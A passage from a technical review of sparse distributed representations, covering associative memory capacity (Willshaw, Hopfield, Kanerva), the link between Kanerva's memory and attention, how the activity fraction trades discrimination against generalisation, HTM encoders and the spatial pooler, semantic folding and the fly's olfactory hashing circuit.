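Continual learning also reduces capacity. The rule only switches connections on, so a memory that keeps learning eventually fills up and loses everything. Dubreuil and colleagues analysed a rule that also switches connections off at random, so that new patterns gradually replace old ones. Its best capacity is 0.083 bits per connection when the network sees each pattern once, and only enormous networks approach that limit. With 10,000 units, the calculated maximum was 7,800 patterns, whereas the large-network formula gives about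 70,000.

All these results assume random codes, and uneven use of elements is especially harmful in this kind of memory because it causes recall errors. In the grid with 2,048 elements and 24,000 pairs, an output element that belongs to twice as many targets as average has a union that is 75% full. It becomes active by mistake in about 1 recall in 24, compared with 1 in 2,048 for an average element. An encoder for such a memory therefore has to use all elements about equally often, as well as keep activity sparse.

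### Comparison with a Hopfield network

The usual benchmark is the Hopfield network, an associative memory for dense patterns. Each of its n units is in state +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store a pattern, the network adds the product of each pair of units' states to the weight between them. To recall a pattern, it starts from a noisy version, and each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until the states stop changing. If the noise is mild enough, the network settles at or very near the stored pattern.

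A Hopfield network can store about 0.138n random patterns. The table compares it with Willshaw's memory at n = 2,048.

| | Willshaw's memory | Hopfield network |
|---|---|---|
| Active elements per pattern | 11 | about half |
| Type of connection | on or off | whole number |
| Patterns stored | 24,000 pairs | 283 |
| Information per pattern | 96 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Total information | 2.3 million bits | 0.58 million bits |
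| Information per connection | 0.55 bits | 0.14 bits |

The sparse memory stores 85 times as many patterns but only four times as much information. Counting patterns exaggerates its advantage because each sparse pattern contains much less information.

The factor of four counts every Hopfield weight, but the weights are symmetric, so only half of them are distinct. Counting only those would double the network's figure to 0.28 bits per weight. However, each weight is a whole number that takes several bits to record, while each of Willshaw's connections takes one, so the sparse memory stores more than four times as much per bit of hardware.

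However, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated that a network with the best possible weights could store about 2n random dense patterns, roughly 14 times the Hopfield figure. For 2,048 units, that is about 4,100 patterns and more than 8 million bits. Finding such weights takes repeated correction, whereas Willshaw's memory and the original Hopfield network learn each pattern in one step. Sparse codes therefore have a large advantage when connections are binary and learning takes a single pass, but dense codes can store as much information or more if weights can be precise and training can be long.

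### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Kanerva wanted to store dense words and still get the benefit of sparse activity. In the example with 1,000-bit words and a million locations, each location has a fixed random address and 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a word.

To write a word at a target address, the memory activates every location whose address differs from the target in at most 447 bits, about 445 locations in all. Each active location adds 1 to its counters where the word has a 1 and subtracts 1 where the word has a 0.

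To read, the memory activates the locations near the given address in the same way and adds up their counters, position by position. It returns a 1 where the sum is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

This works because two unrelated addresses share only about 0.2 activated locations on average. If the memory holds 10,000 words, a read at the exact address of one word picks up all 445 copies of it, along with about 2,000 stray copies of other words, whose contributions largely cancel. For a bit that should be 1, the sum averages 445 with a typical deviation of about 53, so errors are extremely rare. An address with a few wrong bits still activates many of the same locations.

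The memory can also reduce the noise in its own output. In one of Kanerva's demonstrations, it stored nine versions of a 256-bit drawing of a circle, each with 20% noise and each serving as its own address. Given a tenth noisy version as an address, it returned a cleaner circle, and given that circle as the next address, it returned a nearly clean one. If each pattern instead serves as the address for the next, the memory can replay a sequence from any point.

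Capacity is about a tenth of the number of locations. The million-location memory can hold about 96,000 words if one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable and the addresses are exact, though Kanerva recommends storing only 10,000 to 50,000. The capacity per counter is no better than a Hopfield network's, but the designer can add locations without making the words longer, whereas in a Hopfield network the pattern length fixes the capacity.

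Chou (1987) showed in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential* that, with the best settings, capacity can grow exponentially with address length. But if capacity is a fixed share of the number of locations, that number must grow exponentially too.

The fixed addresses act as an encoder that turns a dense address into the SDR of activated locations, and the counters then link that SDR to a dense word. The set of activated locations must be sparse so that the memory can keep items apart, but the stored content can be dense.

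### The link to attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, retrieve information by a mechanism called attention. Each position in a text has a key vector and a value vector. To process a position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query vector with each available key. It multiplies each dot product by β, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials to get a weight. The output is the weighted average of the values. A larger β concentrates the weight on the keys with the largest dot products.

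*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that Kanerva's read step is nearly the same as attention. Keys correspond to the addresses at which words were written, values to the words, and the query to the address used for reading. Each stored word contributes to the sum in proportion to the number of locations that both its address and the query activate. This number falls approximately exponentially as the distance between the two addresses grows, so the weights are close to those of attention.

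The result holds under several conditions.

- The queries and keys must have length 1, so that their dot product depends only on the angle between them and can stand in for the number of differing bits. Standard transformers do not enforce this, although their normalisation layers have a related effect.
- β must suit the radius within which Kanerva's memory activates locations.
- The locations must cover the relevant region of the space well.
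- The match is good only for nearby addresses. At more than twice the radius, two addresses share no locations at all and the weight is zero, while an exponential never reaches zero.

Bricken and Pehlevan tested the idea on trained models. In a transformer variant that scales queries and keys to length 1, the learned values of β lay between 10 and 25. These values are within the range that would be best for Kanerva's memory under different goals, such as tolerating noisy queries or storing as many patterns as possible. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave broadly similar results, but Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer its β. The test is weak because the best β varies widely across those goals, and because the calculation of the best values assumes random patterns, while learned keys aren't random.

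The mathematical link seems sound as an approximation, but it says little about SDRs. The keys and queries in attention are dense vectors. The sparse part of Kanerva's memory is the set of activated locations, and attention has no locations. It computes the weights directly. For their reference values, Bricken and Pehlevan even assume a location at every one of the 2^64 possible addresses, so the storage is no longer sparse. The result is better evidence that attention is a kind of associative memory than that it depends on sparse codes. (Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, also uses Kanerva's design to build networks that resist forgetting.)

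### Dense patterns without the limit

Modern Hopfield networks are the clearest example of a large memory that does not need sparse codes. They store dense patterns, and their capacity can grow exponentially with n.

A modern Hopfield network makes a small change to the original network, which in effect adds up all its stored patterns, each weighted by its dot product with the current state. With n = 2,048, the right pattern has a weight of up to 2,048, while an unrelated one typically has a weight of about 45, positive or negative. A few hundred unrelated patterns together are enough to cause errors. The modern network instead weights each pattern by a much steeper function of the dot product, such as its exponential.

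Suppose the weight is the exponential of 0.1 times the dot product, and the network stores a billion random dense patterns. Given a perfect cue, the right pattern outweighs all the others combined by a factor of about 10^75. If a quarter of the cue's bits are wrong, the factor is still about 10^31, so recall can take a single step. Bricken and Pehlevan note that earlier work had shown that a continuous version of this network becomes attention, a closer link than the one between attention and Kanerva's memory.

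The comparison with Willshaw's memory is not quite fair, because the modern network removes interference between patterns mainly by giving up shared storage. To apply a steep function to each dot product, it must keep every pattern separately or have a dedicated unit for each. Its storage therefore grows with the number of patterns, whereas Willshaw's grid stays the same size as it learns. A billion patterns of 2,048 bits take about two trillion bits, and a straightforward recall compares the cue with all of them.

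Still, it shows that dense codes can also provide a large, noise-tolerant memory. They work extremely well when there is room to keep every pattern and enough computing power to compare them all. Sparse codes are most useful when many patterns must share a fixed set of simple connections.

### A recent set-based memory

Overmann pursues that second approach with a memory that stores associations between sets of active elements. Like Kanerva's memory, it has a greatly enlarged hidden layer with fixed incoming connections and changeable outgoing ones. As in Willshaw's grid, learning switches individual connections on rather than adjusting graded weights. Recall finds stored sets that match part of the input.

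Overmann claims that the memory performs an exact search for the nearest stored item, in a time that does not depend on how many items it holds. Recall time in Willshaw's grid is also independent of the number of items. But a memory of fixed size can recall items exactly only until it fills up, so the claim can hold only up to a capacity limit, which Overmann calculates separately.

The proposal comes with working code, including a version of the core algorithm in C, and its perception example classifies handwritten digits. This is a reasonable check that the mechanism works, but the task is easy by current standards and gives little evidence of how the memory would handle varied real data on a large scale. Overmann's larger claims go well beyond this test. Basic language processing is a goal for future models, the special hardware that would bring energy use down to human levels is hypothetical,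 and the idea that the neocortex and cerebellum run variants of the algorithm is a conjecture.

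## How sparse a code should be

Willshaw's grid worked best with 11 active elements out of 2,048, an activity fraction of about 0.5%. That setting suits a memory that only has to return what it stored. Most learners also have to respond sensibly to new inputs, which is possible only if the codes for those inputs share active elements with codes already learned.

In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi described the choice of sparseness as a trade-off between discrimination (responding differently to similar inputs) and generalisation (responding alike to variations of the same input). They modelled neurons that mix several sources of information through random connections, and found that the fraction of active neurons controls the trade-off. The best fraction depended on the task, but was close to 10% in the realistic cases they analysed.

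A sparse code limits how far learning can spread. If a code uses all its elements equally often, the fraction of one input's active elements that a random input also activates is, on average, equal to the activity fraction. So at 2% activity, at most 4% of inputs can share half or more of a given input's active elements, whatever the encoder, compared with up to 60% at 30% activity.

### A small example

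A linear readout gives each element a weight and adds up the weights of the active ones. Suppose it has to learn about 100 positions on a ring, such as compass directions, from a code with 100 elements. The code for position x switches on w consecutive elements, starting with element x and wrapping round from 99 to 0. The codes for two positions d steps apart have an overlap of w − d, or 0 if d is larger than w. The activity fraction is 2% when w = 2 and 50% when w = 50.

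The readout learns by least squares from positions 0, 25, 50 and 75 only. When several sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the smallest weights.

In the first case, the labels are arbitrary, with +1 for positions 0 and 50 and −1 for positions 25 and 75. In the 2% code, the four positions share no elements, so the readout can give each one any label. In the 50% code, no amount of training can produce this labelling, because positions 0 and 50 together switch on every element exactly once, and so do positions 25 and 75. The outputs for the two pairs must therefore add up to the same total, but the labels require one total to be positive and the other negative.

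When the target is a cosine that goes once round the ring, its values at the four learned positions are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and both codes fit them exactly. At position 10, where the correct value is 0.81, the 50% code gives 0.6 because its output changes linearly between learned positions. The 2% code gives 0 because position 10 shares no elements with any learned position.

| Task | 2% code | 50% code |
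|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary + and − labels, 4 positions | all 16 labellings possible | 14 of 16 possible |
| Arbitrary + and − labels, 20 evenly spaced positions | all possible | about 1 in 9 possible |
| Cosine, error at the 96 unlearned positions | 94% | 5% |

The error is the mean squared error divided by the target's mean square, so a readout that always outputs 0 would have an error of 100%.

With four positions, a 25% code does well at both tasks. Its codes for neighbouring learned positions do not quite overlap, so it can take any labels, and it interpolates exactly as the 50% code does. With 20 positions to label, it has the same kind of problem as the 50% code, and the designer would have to reduce the fraction to 5%. The best fraction therefore depends on both the kind of target and how closely packed the items are.

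### What random expansion does to noise

The codes on the ring come from a simple rule, but most of the theory uses random connections from a small input layer to a much larger one, where only the most strongly driven units become active. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) describes this as a rough model of sensory circuits in several animals, including those for smell in flies.

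The usual reason for expanding a code is to increase its *dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. A higher dimension lets a linear readout separate a larger number of arbitrary groupings. If λᵢ are the variances along those directions, the dimension is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². For the ring it is 66 at 2% activity and only 3 at 50%.

But random expansion also separates inputs that belong together. In *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) studied clusters of inputs, each made of noisy versions of one pattern. They found that random connections amplify the noise, and that sparser codes amplify it more. In a 2015 lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measured noise on a scale from 0 (identical codes) to 1 (unrelated codes). One random expansion raised it from 0.2 to 0.6.

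The effect is easy to calculate for a large input layer of +1s and −1s with random Gaussian weights. Noise of 0.2 means a tenth of the input elements have flipped.

| Activity fraction | Noise after expansion | Active elements that stay active |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.59 | 42% |

In a very sparse layer, most active units are only just above the threshold, so a small change in the input silences many of them. Under the matching rule described earlier, with 40 active elements and a match threshold of 20, about 17 would stay active on average, so the system would usually fail to recognise the input.

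Sparseness still helps here because it reduces the accidental overlaps that random expansion creates between different clusters. With random connections there is therefore a best activity fraction. The readout's error rises sharply when activity falls much below that fraction, and slowly when activity goes above it. With noisy inputs, the error levelled off as the layer grew, although Sompolinsky had expected it to fall to zero.

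Learned connections reverse the effect of sparseness on noise. Babadi and Sompolinsky gave each cluster a random sparse code, then strengthened the connections between that code and the centre of the cluster. With this rule, sparser codes suppress noise better, and at an activity fraction of 1% they remove nearly all of it. Over several successive layers, the noise climbs towards 1 with random connections but eventually falls to 0 with learned ones, even when the first layer increases it.

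However, the learning rule has a large advantage because it receives the centre of every cluster in advance. Sompolinsky calls it a shortcut for unsupervised learning. The rule shows that suitable connections exist, but a real system would have to find the clusters itself, and the members of real categories are rarely scattered evenly around a centre.

### Smooth targets favour denser codes

In both of these theories, a readout sorts patterns into categories. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, asked whether the same answer holds for other tasks. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has a huge layer of small neurons called granule cells. According to classical theories, the activity of these cells is sparse, but it was dense in several recent recordings.

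Their model also has an input layer, a larger layer with random connections and a threshold, and a linear readout trained by least squares. Raising the threshold lowers the activity fraction. They tested the model on two families of tasks.

- In random categorisation, the network learned arbitrary labels for 1,000 patterns, then had to label noisy versions of them. The best activity fraction stayed below 10% however many patterns there were, however noisy they were and however many variables described them.
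- In the smooth tasks, the network saw 30 examples of a continuous function of three variables, then had to predict its value elsewhere. The more slowly the function varied, the denser the best code.

To explain the difference, they broke the target down into waves, from slow to fast. Each wave α has a strength cα in the target and a value λα that measures how strongly the overlaps between codes follow that wave. The expected error is

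C₁ × Σ (cα / (C₂ + λα))²

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every wave. A wave with a large λα adds little to the error, so the network learns it easily. Denser codes have relatively large values for slow waves, and sparser codes spread theirs more evenly.

On the ring, the slowest wave accounts for 41% of the sum of the λ values in the 50% code, and a wave with 11 cycles accounts for about 0.3%. In the 2% code, the figures are 4% and 3.5%. A learner using the 2% code learns a rapidly changing target about as readily as a slow one, so it can infer almost nothing from four examples about the positions in between. Choosing a code by dimension alone would be a mistake for the cosine, because the code with 66 dimensions does far worse than the code with three.

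More recent theory builds on the same mathematics. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (2026) uses it to work out how a circuit's wiring changes which functions it learns easily. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) reaches a similar trade-off from a different direction, by assuming that a system can only judge similarity up to some limited resolution. Identifying items calls for sharp, distinct codes, while generalising calls for coarse, overlapping ones. In its discrimination tasks, the best resolution for generalising is one at which each item counts as similar to about half of the space. (On the ring, the 25% code has this property.)

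Xie and colleagues also modelled four particular jobs that brains do.

| Task | Activity fraction that works well |
|---|---|
| Labelling smells as attractive or aversive, fly | below 10% |
| Predicting where a two-jointed arm will be 0.2 seconds later | much higher than for random categories |
| Cancelling an electric fish's own signals | fairly high, with little gain beyond the fish's estimated level |
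| Adjusting eye movements to head movements | a wide range, including sparse codes |

The electric fish model is the best evidence that a real circuit's activity fraction suits its task, because its parameters were estimated from the animal. Experiments that change the activity fraction are also informative, but most have increased it. Xie and colleagues cite two in which blocking inhibition made activity denser. One impaired flies' ability to tell smells apart, and the other impaired eye-blink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink at a signal. Every theory of sparse coding predicts these impairments. This theory's distinctive prediction is that making activity *sparser* should impair smooth control of movement, and Xie and colleagues offer no experiment that tests it.

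The theory also assumes the best possible linear readout and test inputs that resemble the training inputs. It leaves out the dense connections within a layer typical of the neocortex, so it can't be used to predict what activity fraction the neocortex should have.

### How many inputs each unit needs

A designer also has to decide how many inputs each unit in the larger layer receives. Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found in 2017 that, with random connections, a small number gives the code its highest dimension. For the cerebellum, the best number is close to the four or so inputs that a granule cell has. More inputs become useful if learning can adjust those connections.

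Xie and colleagues repeated the test with smooth targets, holding the total number of connections at 10,000, so giving each unit more inputs meant having fewer units. A small number of inputs was again best for every target they tried. In a model with 7,000 inputs, units with four connections performed as well as units connected to every input. But sparse connections did much worse when each neuron in the input layer carried only one variable, because many units then received nearly the same information.

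Sparse connections and sparse activity have different effects. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (2017) found that sparsely connected networks sped up learning and densely connected ones did not, even though both made activity sparser by a similar amount on average. Sparser activity therefore could not explain the difference in learning speed.

### One setting for every task

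HTM's spatial pooler keeps about 2% of its units active for every input. Keeping the fraction constant across inputs suits detectors with a fixed threshold, but these detectors don't require every layer to use the same fraction, and the theory doesn't support 2% as a universal value. It is a reasonable choice for recognising particular items or attaching arbitrary labels to them, provided that the encoder gives similar codes to noisy versions of the same item. It is probably much too low for predicting a smooth quantity from a few examples.

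More training data can make up for some of this. On the ring, the 2% code interpolates just as the 50% code does once it has learned every second position, which takes 50 examples instead of four. Xie and colleagues found that the choice of activity fraction matters most when training examples are scarce. Sinha (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, proved that a simple linear function of a sparse random expansion can estimate how densely data are distributed, with an error that shrinks as fast as any method can guarantee. So sparse codes can handle smooth problems, but a proof about how fast the error shrinks doesn't show that they are the best choice for a small sample.

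Work on artificial networks also suggests, though less directly, that no single level of sparsity suits every case. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to play four Atari games using fixed random image features. The number of active units in the next layer rose with the estimated complexity of the game. For Pong, between 3 and 14 units were active whether the layer had 32, 64 or 128, so the percentage fell as the layer grew. When the features were trained too, the agents used nearly all of a 64-unit layer for every game, so the pattern may be peculiar to fixed random features. In language models, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that how much activity a model can do without varies by task.

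A system could also choose the number of active elements for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) does this in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activity as a sparse code. It predicts how complex a piece of text is, then allows more active units for more complex text. HTM's detectors rely on a constant number of active elements, so a system that varies this number would need thresholds that change with it.

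None of this rules out a common format. In the models of Xie and colleagues, the same wiring works for both smooth and arbitrary tasks, and only the threshold has to change. But a learner that uses SDRs for everything would need to adjust its activity fraction to the task, or a designer would have to do it.

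## Turning data into sparse codes

An encoder turns data such as temperatures, dates, words and images into SDRs. Some encoders follow fixed rules that a designer writes for one kind of data. Others learn from examples or use random connections.

### Rules for an encoder

Purdy gives four rules for encoders in HTM systems.

1. Similar inputs should have overlapping codes.
2. The same input should always produce the same code.
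3. All codes should have the same length.
4. All codes should have about the same activity fraction, with enough active elements to survive noise.

The second rule protects earlier learning. If the code for Monday changed halfway through training, what the system had learned about Mondays would be tied to a code that no longer occurs. Purdy therefore advises against encoders with random or adaptive parts. For the fourth rule, Purdy recommends at least 20 to 25 active elements and accepts codes with about 1% to 35% of their elements active.

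The strict form of the first rule is the ranking requirement mentioned earlier. If one pair of inputs is closer than another, its codes should overlap more.

### Encoding a number

Purdy's main example is an outdoor temperature between 0 and 100°F. The encoder divides the range into 100 steps of one degree. Each code has 21 consecutive active elements, starting at the element with the same number as the step. The vector therefore needs 100 + 21 − 1 = 120 elements, numbered 0 to 119. (A reading of exactly 100°F would fall in a 101st step, so the program has to put it in the last one.)

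| Temperatures | Active elements | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | 50–70 and 51–71 | 20 |
| 50 and 55 | 50–70 and 55–75 | 16 |
| 50 and 60 | 50–70 and 60–80 | 11 |
| 50 and 71 | 50–70 and 71–91 | 0 |

Two values d steps apart share 21 − d elements, and values 21 or more steps apart share none. Even this simple encoder breaks the strict form of the first rule, because 0 shares no elements with either 30 or 90. Ranking every distance correctly would require 99 active elements out of 198 in each code, which would make the codes dense.

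*Discrete approach to machine learning* (Kashitsyn and Shabanov, 2025) sets a looser requirement. Two inputs should be within some chosen distance of each other exactly when their codes are within some chosen distance of each other. The temperature encoder meets this requirement, since two temperatures are at most 10 steps apart exactly when their codes have an overlap of 11 or more. This is enough for a system that compares codes using a match threshold.

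With 21 of 120 elements active, the activity fraction is 17.5%, which is not very sparse. Using 1,000 steps of a tenth of a degree increases the vector to 1,020 elements and reduces the activity fraction to 2.1%, but temperatures more than about two degrees apart then share no active elements. This is the limit on generalisation described in the last section.

HTM handles this in two steps. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (Bera, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that preserves similarity and a spatial pooler that then reduces activity to about 2% to 5%. The encoder's output is closer to a raw input format than to the very sparse codes in Numenta's calculations. It also uses its elements unevenly, with element 0 active only for the lowest step and each element from 20 to 99 active for 21 steps. The false-match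 formulas for random codes don't apply to it.

This encoder needs a fixed range, and any temperature above 100°F gets the same code as the highest step. Purdy removes the limit with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a number into a seemingly random one. The encoder still uses 21 consecutive steps for each value, but the hash function chooses which element stands for each step. Neighbouring values still share most of their steps, so their codes overlap, and the range can be any length.

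However, hashing makes distant values overlap by chance. They share about 3.7 active elements on average in a vector of 120, but only about 0.4 in a vector of 1,000, so hashing needs longer vectors. Each element also represents several unrelated ranges, so only the whole set of active elements identifies the value. This conflicts with Numenta's definition, in which every bit has a meaning.

A designer can also change what counts as similar. An encoder that uses logarithms treats 4,000 and 5,000 as equally close to each other as 4 and 5. One that uses the difference between successive readings gives similar codes to similar changes, so a machine's heating pattern can produce similar codes on warm and cold days.

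### Categories, dates and positions

The simplest encoder for unrelated categories, such as product numbers, gives each category its own block of elements. This amounts to a local code with every element repeated, so it tolerates noise but doesn't represent similarity between categories. An encoder for weekday or weekend, for example, can use 100 elements, with 50 active for weekdays and the other 50 for weekends.

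Days of the week are ordered and cyclic. Purdy encodes them like numbers but lets the active elements wrap around from the end of the vector to the beginning, as in the ring of compass directions earlier. Friday then overlaps with Thursday and Saturday, and Sunday's active elements are split between the two ends of the vector.

In this code, Friday is as similar to Saturday as it is to Thursday, which would be wrong for commuter traffic. The designer can correct this by joining the cyclic code and the weekday-or-weekend code end to end. The overlap of two joined codes is the sum of the overlaps of their parts, so the number of active elements in each part sets that feature's weight. Purdy recommends giving the parts similar numbers of active elements so that none dominates. Cui and colleagues encoded passenger count, time of day and day of the week for their taxi forecasts.

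The encoder for positions divides a map into squares ten feet wide. To encode a location, it hashes each of the 25 squares in the five-by-five block around that location to an element of the vector. Moving one square sideways keeps 20 of the 25 squares, and moving five or more keeps none. Purdy illustrates this with a vector of 100 elements but recommends something nearer 1,000. The longer vector matters because with 100 elements, the 25 squares would land on only about 22 different elements, and two distant positions would share about five of them by accident.

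A car on a motorway would leave such a small block almost at once, so its successive codes would have nothing in common. Purdy therefore enlarges the block as speed rises, for example to nine by nine squares, while keeping the number of active elements constant. A second hash function gives every square a weight, and the encoder keeps only the 15 squares in the block with the highest weights. Because each square's weight is fixed, overlapping blocks tend to keep some of the same squares.

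All these encoders depend on someone's judgement about the data, which matters for the claim that SDRs are a common format. *A Two-Layer Self-Organizing Map with Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) objects that HTM's special input codes can be difficult to produce when data change often and predictions must be nearly immediate. This seems overstated for numbers and dates, which take only a few simple steps to encode. The objection is stronger for images and text, because nobody can write down all the features that matter.

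### The spatial pooler

The spatial pooler learns its connections from the data. Its input can be any binary vector, but is usually the output of an encoder. The version that Cui and colleagues tested has 1,024 units and works as follows.

1. Each unit has a possible connection to every input element. The connection has a strength between 0 and 1, called its permanence, and works only if the permanence is at least 0.5. The permanences start at random, so about half of the connections work at first.
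2. Each unit counts the active inputs that reach it through working connections, then multiplies the count by its boost factor.
3. The 2% of units with the highest results, about 20, become active and the rest stay silent. This is a k-winners-take-all rule.
4. Each winner raises the permanence of its connections to active inputs by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.02. The losing units don't change.
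5. Each unit compares its own recent activity, a, with the average of its neighbours, ā, over roughly the last 1,000 inputs. Its boost factor becomes exp(−100(a − ā)).

Similar inputs produce similar counts, so they tend to have many of the same winners. For images, each unit connects only to a small patch and competes only with nearby units. If the average unit is active for 2% of inputs, the boost factor multiplies the count of a unit that is never active by 7.4 and the count of a unit active for 4% of inputs by 0.14.

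The two step sizes in the learning rule determine how specialised a unit becomes. With gains of 0.1 and losses of 0.02, a connection grows on average if its input is active in more than a sixth of the cases where the unit wins. A unit can therefore keep connections for several patterns. When Cui and colleagues trained the pooler on images of paired bars, units typically responded to more than one bar. With a loss of 0.05, which raises the cut-off to a third, most units responded to a single bar segment.

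Learning made the codes much less sensitive to noise. Cui and colleagues trained the pooler on 100 random inputs. Before training, even a small change to an input produced a very different code. After 40 passes through the set, they could replace 40% of an input's active elements without changing its code. This tested only whether the pooler recognises damaged copies of familiar patterns. Random inputs have no natural neighbours, so the test couldn't show whether the pooler assigns sensible codes to new inputs that merely resemble old ones.

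The spatial pooler also doesn't follow Purdy's second rule, since the code for an input can change as the connections change. When Cui and colleagues switched to a new set of inputs, the pooler adapted and forgot the old set, because boosting pushes every unit to represent current data. Any later stage that had learned the old codes would have to learn again. Cui and colleagues recommend monitoring how stable the codes are, which is sensible, but the designer still has to choose between codes that stay the same and codes that fit the latest data.

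It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from each part of the algorithm. Mnatzaganian, Fokoué and Kudithipudi concluded in *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler* (2016) that boosting is a secondary learning mechanism. The taxi forecasts described earlier suggest that boosting can matter more than that, since learning helped little without it.

### Semantic folding

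Cortical.io, a company that makes text-processing software, uses a method called semantic folding to turn words into SDRs. *Semantic Folding Theory And its Application in Semantic Fingerprinting* (Webber, 2015) describes four steps.

1. Choose a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, and cut it into short snippets.
2. Arrange the snippets on a grid of 128 by 128 positions so that snippets with many words in common are close together.
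3. For each word, switch on every grid position where a snippet contains that word.
4. Read the grid as one vector of 16,384 elements.

Two words overlap if they occur in the same places on the grid. Webber's code for "apple" has 328 active elements, or 2% of the total. They cover several senses of the word, which a program can separate by repeatedly finding the word with the largest overlap and removing the shared elements. For "apple" this gives "computer", then "fruit", then "records". Subtracting the code for "Porsche" from the code for "jaguar" removes the elements for sports cars and leaves those for big cats.

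To encode a document, the program adds up the codes of its words and keeps the positions with the highest totals. This keeps topics that several words share and usually removes meanings that only one word has. In a text about orchards, for example, few other words would add to the positions in the code for "apple" that relate to computers.

The designer still chooses the snippet length and the documents, and both affect the resulting codes. With snippets of one to three sentences, "Socrates" is close to "Plato", but longer snippets move it closer to "philosophy" and "truth". A grid built from medical papers gives words their medical senses.

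Unlike documents, words don't have a constant activity fraction, because a common word occurs in many more snippets than a rare one. This breaks Purdy's fourth rule. Webber warns that a rare word can have a low overlap with a common word even if they share all of the rare word's active elements, so a fixed match threshold would work badly. Dividing the overlap by the number of active elements helps.

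Webber also argues that the grid makes codes robust, because an element that shifts to a neighbouring position still represents a similar topic. But plain overlap counts only elements in identical positions, so the grid adds this robustness only if the comparison also takes nearby positions into account, as some of Cortical.io's measures do.

### The fly's smell circuit

Fruit flies make sparse codes for smells without designing features or learning the connections that produce the code. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes the fly's circuit as three steps.

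1. Fifty types of receptor respond to a smell, and the circuit rescales their activity so that a strong smell and a weak one have about the same average.
2. The 50 signals spread out to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each cell adds up the signals from about six types, chosen more or less at random.
3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells, leaving about 100.

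The fly's smell circuit uses random expansion followed by k-winners-take-all. Its connections are random but fixed, so the same smell produces the same code, apart from noise. Similar smells produce overlapping codes, so a fly that has learned to avoid one smell can also avoid similar ones.

Dasgupta and colleagues turned the circuit into a method for similarity search, which means finding the stored items most like a given one. They compared it with the conventional method, *locality-sensitive hashing*, which multiplies each item by a matrix of random numbers and keeps k results as a short dense code. The fly version keeps the k most active of a much larger number of units. They tested how well each method found the 200 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 items in a set of 10,000, scoring a perfect ranking as 100%.

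With k = 4, the fly version scored 44.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while the conventional method scored 16.0%. Much of the gain comes from the competition between units. On SIFT, a set of image descriptions, choosing the four most active units gave 32.4%, compared with 17.7% for four units chosen at random in advance. Replacing the dense random numbers with sparse connections of 0 or 1 barely changed accuracy and cut the computation to about a twentieth.

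The headline comparison on MNIST favors the fly version, which uses ten units for every input dimension. Senge (2026), in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, points out that this takes about 98 times as much arithmetic as the conventional method at k = 4. Senge's rerun reproduced the pattern, with the fly version ahead by a factor of 3.1, but the conventional method did better on every dataset when allowed the same amount of arithmetic. The fly's code has an advantage per active element, which could be useful on hardware whose resource use depends mainly on the number of active elements, but Senge did not test such hardware.

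The conventional method in that comparison keeps precise numbers, while the fly's code is binary. Senge reduced the conventional codes to one bit per result and compared the two methods on smell data. With 5% of Kenyon cells active, the fly version scored about 10% lower than the conventional one when both used the same storage, but 33% higher when both used the same amount of arithmetic.

Senge also replaced the random connections with the real wiring of four flies, taken from complete maps of the relevant circuit. The real wiring typically did worse than randomly shuffled versions with the same number of connections per neuron, by a median of 1.6%. Real flies connect some receptor types to far more Kenyon cells than others. In one hemisphere, a single type reaches 473 cells, compared with an average of about 195. Evening out these connections improved retrieval by 4% to 6% on average. An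 engineer therefore has no reason to copy the fly's exact wiring for general search, although the unevenness may help the fly with smells that matter to it, such as food.

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the same scheme may operate in other brain areas. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) objects that the scheme needs a 40-fold expansion and competition across the whole population, whereas area CA1 of the hippocampus is at most 1.5 times as large as CA3, the area that feeds it. This is a good objection for CA1, but it doesn't apply to the whole hippocampus. Dasgupta and colleagues' candidate is the rat's dentate gyrus, where about 30,000 input cells feed 1.2 million others, a 40-fold expansion.

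Random connections can't adapt to the data, and as shown earlier, they amplify noise. *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with connections that learn by a local rule, and its method beat the published results of several other hashing methods. *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) trained a similar network on text. The network's sparse binary codes for words performed about as well as existing dense embeddings and took less training time and memory.

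### A comparison of encoding methods

Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, compared four ways of encoding 1,000 MNIST digits as vectors of 1,024 elements with 16 active (1.6%). Three of the methods divide the elements into 16 groups of 64 and activate one element in each group.

| Method | How it chooses the 16 active elements |
|---|---|
| Dictionary learning | describes the image as a weighted sum of learned parts and keeps the 16 largest weights |
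| Gumbel autoencoder | trains a network to rebuild the image from one choice in each group |
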